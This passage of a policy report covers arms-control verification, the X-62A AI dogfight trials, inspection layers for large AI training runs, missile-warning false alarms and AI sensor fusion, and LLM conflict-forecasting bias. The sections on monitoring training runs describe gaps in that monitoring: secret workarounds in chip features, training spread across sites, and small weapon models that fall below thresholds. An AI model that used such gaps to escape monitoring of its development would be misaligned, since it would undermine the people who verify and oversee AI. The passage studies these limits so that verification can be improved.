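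Observers can use the data to work out how much a missile carries, because the same thrust accelerates a heavier load more slowly. Suppose the pressure readings imply a thrust of 50,000 newtons. If the missile's accelerometer reads 10 metres per second squared, the mass at that moment is 50,000 ÷ 10, or 5,000 kilograms. A reading of 8 would mean 6,250 kilograms. Observers can also use telemetry to count how many warheads the missile can carry, because it can show each small manoeuvre the last stage makes to aim and release one.

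The START treaty of 1991 limited each side's warheads and the total weight its missiles could carry. Encryption would have hidden the test data needed to check those limits, so the treaty banned it, with a few exceptions. It also banned jamming the signals, sending them in a narrow beam, or storing the measurements in a capsule for later recovery. After each test, the two sides exchanged tapes of the data and the information needed to interpret them.

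The successor treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. It did not limit the weight that missiles could carry, so verification depended less on telemetry, and each side had to share data from at most five tests a year. The exchanges ended in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits on warheads and launchers, its provisions for inspections and data exchange, and its ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring satellites. Each country can still track the other's tests with radar and satellites, but neither has to make the telemetry readable.

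### The X-62A air combat trials

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that different computer programs can fly it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, used it for air combat trials with the US Air Force. In April 2024, DARPA announced that AI programs had flown the aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In some of these flights, it fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other.

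Someone with a good camera near Edwards Air Force Base in California could have filmed two jets turning around each other. The film would show how tightly the X-62A turned and whether it got behind its opponent. It would also show people in the cockpit, because the X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch off the software. DARPA said the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

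The film could not show whether software was in control. In an F-16, the pilot's stick sends electrical commands to a computer, which moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In the X-62A, an AI program can send commands through the same computer, so a turn looks the same from the ground whether the pilot or the program commanded it.

In May 2024 the Air Force let reporters from the Associated Press and NBC watch a flight with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat. Kendall was a witness, but he led the service promoting the technology. The reporters could confirm that the flight took place and question the people involved, but they had to take the developers' word for which program was running and what it had been trained to do.

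Unencrypted telemetry could help here, as it did with missiles. If the aircraft transmitted the position of the stick, the AI program's commands and the moments when control passed between pilot and program, outsiders could see whether the pilot or the program was flying. No treaty requires such transmissions. The data would describe only the software version that flew that day, and DARPA's team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights.

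Good results in a trial are also weak evidence about rare failures. Even if one unchanged program completed 21 flights without a mistake, it could fail on up to about 13 per cent of flights (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). That estimate would apply only to similar flights. In a trial, the organisers know the weather, the opponent and the rules, while a real enemy may jam the sensors or use tactics that the program has never encountered.

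Outsiders learn nothing from a simulated test unless the developer publishes it. A developer can run a million simulated dogfights without flying an aircraft or sending a radio signal, and people outside the building cannot distinguish this from other computer work. Outsiders could watch one contest in August 2020 only because DARPA streamed it. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but the program received exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors might not provide.

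### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Some government officials can check what outsiders can't. In the United States, this is partly the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 to have someone independent of the armed services judge whether new weapons worked under realistic conditions. The director's office approves test plans for major weapons and sends Congress an annual report, much of which is public.

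In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said that an internal review had found redundant work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year and help get weapons to troops faster. The complaint about duplication has some merit, since each armed service has its own test organisation.

But those organisations belong to the services that want to buy the weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The objection is especially strong for AI, because frequent software updates create more work for testers. The public reports may also describe fewer problems, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether the weapons had improved or fewer people were testing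 them.

### Monitoring large training runs

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, along with a lot of electricity and cooling. Inspectors under a treaty could therefore monitor the training instead of waiting for a test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into checking that the computing a country declares follows the rules and checking that it has no undeclared computing. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if fully developed.

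| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What each chip ran, from protected logs | A supplier could build in a secret way round them |
| Devices that copy data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the declared work explains | Inspectors need trusted computers to re-run some of the work |
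| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know, including secret sites | Few people may know, and they may stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden chips, sites and plans | Third parties can't easily check it |

Power readings can help to check a country's accounts, though they can't identify a training run on their own. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is 21.6 million chip-hours. Its operator declares jobs that add up to 20.5 million, and inspectors re-run samples of them on computers that both sides trust. If the samples match and the power readings fit the total, 1.1 million chip-hours remain unexplained, so a banned training run that needed 5 million could not have taken place there.

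The training could have been spread across five such data centres, which together would have 5.5 million unexplained chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that training distributed over many sites could force inspectors to monitor even fairly small sites. It suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have enough outside bandwidth to send answers to users but not enough to exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups.

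The layers can cover each other's gaps. If a government tampered with the chips' logs, the power meters and network devices would still record what the chips did. None of those instruments would detect a secret data centre that inspectors had never visited, but a builder or engineer might report it. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation and all six worked independently, about 1.6 per cent of violations would escape them all. But a government that can intimidate its engineers can probably weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

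Much of this equipment did not exist when Baker and colleagues wrote. They expected that a determined state could get round the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. Whistleblower and interview programmes need no new technology and could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that wanted to hide something.

### Why this misses the model on a drone

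Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing so that inspectors would not intrude on ordinary users. This exclusion also covers the software most likely to select a drone's target. A program that recognises tanks in a camera image is tiny compared with a leading language model and has to run on a small computer, such as the Nvidia Jetsons in Russian drones.

Training an image-recognition program for a weapon on eight chips for three days would take 576 chip-hours. The unexplained chip-hours at the data centre in the earlier example would allow more than 1,900 such training runs. A developer who started from a free recognition program would need even fewer chip-hours. A threshold low enough to catch such work would also cover universities, hospitals and car makers, and inspectors would still have to work out which image-recognition programs were for weapons.

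Monitoring would be more useful for large models like Claude, which the US military uses within Maven. It could reveal that a company had trained such a model, and perhaps how the model performed in agreed tests, but not whether officers later used the model to rank targets, because the same model can also summarise reports or write code.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Daley argues that better monitoring instruments could make such a deal harder, because the programs that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from the data. A rival could learn from chip logs how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could put its computers to military use. It could also store the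 data and learn more from it later with better AI.

A government that fears spying will share less data, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then cite that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Daley cites as a precedent the arguments over decoupling, a real way to hide a nuclear test. Opponents of a test ban assumed that decoupling would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was and what a cheater would risk.

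The test-ban talks also provide some evidence against Daley's argument. The Harvard Crimson wrote in 1963 that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted, and the number of inspections Washington demanded had fallen. Better monitoring seems to have brought the two sides closer, though not close enough to agree. But a data centre's logs may reveal a company's most valuable work, while a seismometer records little besides shaking, so Daley's argument is more convincing for computing than for seismic monitoring. It remains a prediction, since no two rivals have yet tried to monitor each other's AI training.

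Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that answers the agreed question and reveals as little else as possible, and to let the monitored country check what the other side has collected and kept. Daley also wants joint technical trials before governments fix their positions, like those of the Group of Scientific Experts but completed in much less than the two decades those took. The trials would have to measure both how reliably and how quickly a method detects a forbidden training run. If inspectors discover the run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they can report the violation but not prevent it.

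## Missile and conflict warning when data are missing or false

Inspectors who suspect a forbidden training run may have weeks to check it, while officers who see signs of a nuclear missile attack have minutes to decide whether the signs are real. War forecasters have more time than those officers, but many of their programs learn from news reports, which an internet shutdown can cut off.

### How missile warning works

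A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of its flight, but satellites can detect the heat of the exhaust from tens of thousands of kilometres away. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the American satellites of the time swept a row of about 6,000 infrared detectors across the image of the Earth every ten seconds. Sunlight reflected from clouds and snow can look like a launch.

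The Soviet Union reduced false alarms by aiming its satellites at the American missile fields from the side, past the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile stood out against black space. Forden and colleagues believe the detectors also recorded only narrow infrared bands, in which hot exhaust glows and the atmosphere absorbs most reflected sunlight. The atmosphere also hides the missile in those bands until it has climbed at least 10 kilometres, so the design gave up roughly the first minute of warning.

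Large ground radars detect the missile or its warheads later, once they rise above the horizon, and measure where they are heading. During the Cold War, satellites could give the United States 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack, while its older radars gave about 15. Officers might therefore have had to wait ten minutes or more for the radars to confirm a satellite's detection, and a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in less time than that.

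The American military calls the use of two different kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the rules that US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and may since have replaced. Under these rules, crews pick out a possible launch from background noise, work out whether it threatens anyone, and then notify the command centres. The rules state that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

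Warning priorities also differ by missile. Troops within range of short-range missiles have little time to take cover, so their commanders want the fastest possible warning and accept more false reports. Warning of an attack on North America has to be "unambiguous". Both kinds of warning use the same infrared satellites, so one fault could mislead both groups of users.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

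On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Attack simulation software being used to test the computers had reached the live displays. The head of the warning command later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

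Officers exposed the error within minutes by checking the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. This check worked because the false data had entered the system downstream of the sensors. The same check exposed another error in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip filled the displays with changing numbers of missiles.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. The sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the detectors. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars,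 which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger of nuclear war "somewhat exaggerated", although Petrov often gets the credit for preventing one. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and there is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it. At most, its officers would have sought a preliminary command, which opens the channels for a launch order. Soviet leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before giving that order.

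On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. It resembled an American submarine-launched Trident missile, and its path was consistent with an attempt to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Russia's satellites could show that no missiles had been launched from American land bases, which probably reassured its commanders. Russia has never published an official account, so Forden and colleagues infer this from the condition of the satellites. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig doubts it.

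### What one alarm means

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in ten million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. In ten million hours, more than 1,100 years, it would give about 1,000 false alarms and probably detect one attack. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore about 0.1 per cent.

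The rule for combining reports from witnesses gives the same result:

odds after one alarm = (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × (0.99 ÷ 0.0001) ≈ 0.001

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 9,900, to about 9.8 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance. But if both sensors rely on the same faulty data, the second alarm was bound to follow the first, and the chance stays near 0.1 per cent.

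If just one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, the chance of attack when both sound is only about 9 per cent. The table also gives results for a crisis in which the chance of attack has risen to one in 10,000 an hour.

| What the officers see | Chance of attack in a quiet hour | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, with no second sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
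| One alarm, while a working second sensor shows nothing | 0.001% | 1% |
| Two alarms from the same faulty data | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, with 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 9% | 99% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | 99.99% |

Nobody knows the real chance of an attack, so officers have to judge how likely one is. Petrov did this when he considered a surprise attack unlikely. The same alarm would have been much harder to dismiss if the Soviet Union and the United States had already been fighting. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argues that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have led to more dangerous reactions at a time of serious tension.

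Some safeguards also become weaker in a crisis. Under the 2011 American rules, an operator at a regional warning station must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which prevents accidental releases. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one.

### AI that combines the sensors

Software is well suited to comparing satellite and radar data within minutes, and an AI program could combine both feeds into a single estimate of the chance of an attack. If the program treats the feeds as independent when a shared computer has corrupted both, it will report a 91 per cent chance instead of the correct figure of about 0.1 per cent. Officers could still catch the mistake by checking each sensor's raw data, as they did in 1979, but only if the system gives them access to that data and they have time.

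Supporters argue that better analysis would prevent false alarms. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that AI could help decision-makers assess threats and avoid close calls like those of the Cold War. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes similar arguments in China. A 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable.

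The calculation only partly supports this argument. If AI cut one sensor's false alarms by 90 per cent, a single alarm in a quiet hour would still have only a 1 per cent chance of being real. The sensor would give a false alarm about every 11 years, so many officers would serve a whole posting without seeing one. Podvig thinks Soviet crews dismissed false alarms partly because they knew the system was unreliable. Crews with a better system might be less ready to doubt it when it failed.

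The other main objection is that AI would have no real attacks to learn from. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train it on test launches and simulations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI could therefore fail in a real event. A program trained on simulated attacks might have classified the test data behind the 1979 false alarm as a real attack, because that data also simulated one. The alignment that caused the 1983 false alarm was rare and may have been the first since the satellites entered service the year before, so a program might have had no example of it to learn from.

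There is good evidence that nuclear warning systems already use AI, but little evidence of what it does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that American early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) reports that nuclear operations have used automation and AI for decades. Saalman lists AI in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, but relies largely on technical journals, news and industry reports because the government publishes so little. None of these sources establishes whether software or a person judges that an alarm is real.

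Political promises mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, which comes after the warning. In 2024 China and the United States affirmed that people should control that decision. A president could keep that promise and still order a launch because of a false warning from software. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to a vaguer phrase about human control over "relevant weapon systems". *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 insisted that people must make nuclear decisions, but that they reached no consensus on measures and the United States did not attend.

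### Attacks on warning radars

Early in the 2026 war, Iran attacked the radars that the United States and its partners use to detect missiles. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that Iran apparently destroyed an AN/TPY-2, a radar that guides missile defences, in Jordan. Iran also damaged the much larger AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar on the first day. Only 16 AN/TPY-2s existed, and each costs roughly $250 to $300 million and takes years to build.

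Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the Qatar radar's three faces. The Aviationist (2026) found that ground photographs that appeared in April were consistent with this but did not show whether the radar still worked. Each face covers about a third of the horizon, so the radar may have lost coverage in some directions and kept it in others. Small holes can also disable a radar that looks almost intact. TWZ could not find the original source of claims that damaged radars had delayed alerts about Iranian missiles.

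Another supposed radar loss, at the US naval base in Bahrain, was probably a hit on satellite communications equipment. A video showed a drone hitting a large dome that many people took for a radar, but later satellite pictures indicated that the equipment there was for communications. Such a hit can still weaken a warning system, because a working sensor is of little use if its data cannot reach the people who need it.

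The radars in the Gulf mainly watch for missiles from Iran and its allies, but they also send data to America's global missile defence network. TWZ points out that having fewer radars leaves fewer ways to check whether a detection is false. In the crisis column of the table, the chance of an attack falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent if a second sensor is working and detects nothing. If someone has destroyed that sensor, the lack of a detection is not evidence either way, so the chance stays at 50 per cent.

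Jamming can remove a check in the same way, though often only temporarily. When noise appears on a radar screen, the crew at least knows that something is wrong. A false echo that imitates a missile is worse, because the crew may count it as confirmation. Warning systems therefore need to report gaps in their coverage as well as detections. The 2011 American rules rate the coverage of each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 per cent but less than 75, and red if it covers less than 25. Regional stations must immediately report any outage that they expect to last more than two minutes.

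Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars in May 2024 were potentially dangerous because those radars are part of Russia's system for warning of nuclear attack. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that drones damaged at least one of two radars at Armavir. At Orsk, satellite pictures showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. The United States told Ukraine it was concerned that Russia might see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent. A senior Russian diplomat threatened an "asymmetrical response".

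Ukrainian officials said the radars at Armavir and Orsk monitored their forces, drones and missiles. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, checked this claim using the curvature of the Earth and the height of the antennas. He found that the Armavir radar could help detect ballistic missiles from a narrow part of southern Ukraine, but could help detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. He thought the Orsk radar, which faces Kazakhstan, was even less likely to have helped. Ukraine may have believed otherwise, but his calculation makes the military case for attacking Orsk look weak.

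Russia's published doctrine makes gaps in its missile warning more worrying. Since 2020 it has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, before anything has exploded. Podvig suspects that Russia still prefers to wait for explosions and that the wording is partly meant to leave an attacker uncertain. If he is right, a damaged radar is less likely to lead to a mistaken launch.

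More satellites could replace some of the lost checks. The United States is building a network in low orbit to detect and track missiles, although the GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) recommends being more realistic and open about the risks to delivering it. Drones cannot reach these satellites, but if the satellites replaced radars instead of adding to them, both checks could depend on the same kind of sensor and perhaps the same ground computers.

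### What outsiders could add in minutes and in days

Third parties can do almost nothing to verify a missile alarm in the minutes after it sounds. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, put the US president's decision time in 1979 at three to seven minutes in his memoir. Commercial satellite pictures usually take hours to arrive, and the test-ban organisation's seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion but not a missile in flight. An outside body would need its own infrared satellites to check an alarm in time. The states known to operate such a missile-warning system, including the United States, Russia and China, are nuclear powers.

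Advance notice of a launch is more useful. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches and to identify the launch and impact areas. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with more than 140 member states, also covers space rockets.

Advance notice of a launch helps only if it is precise and reaches the radar crew. According to the Nuclear Museum, Norway sent a notice for its research rocket in December 1994, with a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. It never reached the Russian crews. Even if it had, they would not have known on which of the 27 days to expect the rocket. Norway changed its procedures afterwards. Even with a precise notice, crews have to compare a rocket's path with the announced one, because an attacker could send a notice as cover.

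In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share warning data. A later agreement provided for a joint centre in Moscow staffed by American and Russian officers, but it never opened. Forden argues that it would have added little. American defence officials admitted to him that its only use in 1995 would have been to pass on Norway's notice of a rocket launch. In a real crisis, Russia would not have believed an American officer who said that the United States had launched nothing.

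That objection is convincing for an attack by one of the two partners, but weaker for a launch by a third country, because neither partner would have the same reason to lie about it. Passing on Norway's notice would also have helped, since the lack of it was a main cause of the 1995 alarm. Officers who already knew each other might have cleared up other misunderstandings. But a centre that only repeated American data could not independently check American intentions. Forden would prefer to help Russia improve its own sensors.

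Third parties can contribute more when they have days to work. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty published commercial satellite images that showed which Russian radar Ukraine had damaged, and Acton's public calculations tested Ukraine's reason for attacking it. Both could limit exaggerated claims about how much radar coverage Russia had lost, though neither could restore that coverage.

An outside inquiry might also have helped after the 1979 alarm. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, privately wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Independent engineers could have examined the fault and told both governments what they found,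 but the United States would have had to give them access to one of its most secret computer systems.

### Forecasting violence from reports

Conflict forecasts predict violence weeks or months ahead, and aid agencies can use them to decide where to send food and staff. Forecasting programs are usually trained on databases of past violence. ACLED, one of the largest, compiles events from news reports, aid organisations and governments. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) stresses that ACLED therefore records reported violence. The study found more events in countries with more people, which could be because more violence occurs there or because more people are there to report it.

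English-language news covers some conflicts far more than others. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared the number of conflict events recorded by ACLED in 22 countries with the number of English-language articles about them. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than 200 times as many. Nemkova then asked two language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would be more than 30 per cent above their recent level.

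The models' predictions appeared to depend on the country rather than the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 test cases from the least-covered countries and was right in 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most-covered countries and missed all five that occurred. A simple statistical model, given 11 facts about recent violence and no other information about the country, scored 0.40 on a measure that combines how many escalations a method catches with how many of its warnings are right. Llama scored 0.37 and GPT-4o scored 0.33, which is also the score for always predicting escalation.

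This comparison was somewhat unfair because the language models received only the country's name and the dates. But when Nemkova gave them the number of events in the previous three months, their scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. Newer models may well do better, but no model can fix the study's reliance on ACLED for both the facts about recent violence and the correct answers. If nobody reported an escalation, a forecast of calm would count as correct.

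### When a shutdown looks like calm

An internet shutdown can distort a forecast both when it starts and when it ends. In this invented example, deaths double during a shutdown and then stay at that level.

| Month | Actual deaths | Share reported | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shutdown | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| During the shutdown | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| After reconnection | 200 | 80% | 160 |

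A program that reads only the last column detects a fall of a quarter in reported deaths in the month when actual deaths doubled. When the connection returns, reported deaths jump to more than two and a half times the previous month's figure, and the program detects an escalation that happened a month earlier. If developers later train a new program on these figures, it may learn that shutdowns reduce violence.

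In 2016 the political scientist Nils Weidmann compared news-based records of attacks in Afghanistan with US military reports and found that attacks were more likely to make the news in areas with mobile phone coverage. A network shutdown would have a similar effect, but the comparison is imperfect because areas without coverage also tend to be more remote, while a shutdown can cut off a capital city.

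*The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) tries to correct for missing deaths by using expert judgement to estimate a range of plausible tolls behind a reported number. Forecasters could use that range in place of a single figure, but an average correction will still be too small for a month when a government has cut off a whole country. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) deals with events that enter the database late. If counts for past weeks usually grew by a quarter as late reports came in, a forecaster could multiply the latest count by 1.25. That factor would also be wrong during a shutdown, because the usual delay no longer applies.

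A better approach is to estimate the share of deaths reported during the shutdown itself. If it is 30 per cent, 60 reported deaths imply 200. If it could be from 20 to 50 per cent, they imply between 120 and 300. With an earlier level of 100, escalation by Nemkova's definition is likely but not certain. The forecaster should publish that range and mark the month as poorly observed, much as the OSCE monitors in Ukraine listed the places their patrols could not reach.

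Forecasters can also use data that do not depend on the internet, such as seismic records, radar damage maps and counts of refugees at a border. An internet shutdown is also evidence, since governments may impose one because they expect unrest or plan a crackdown. Iran's shutdown began during mass protests, weeks before the war. A forecasting program could use internet traffic as a separate input and learn how often violence followed past shutdowns, if someone later established what had happened during them.

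Developers can test how a forecasting program would handle an internet shutdown by taking a well-documented war, deleting 70 per cent of the reports from the weeks just before and during the worst fighting, and checking whether the program still warns of escalation. Deleting reports from random months would make the test too easy, because governments often cut the internet when violence is rising.
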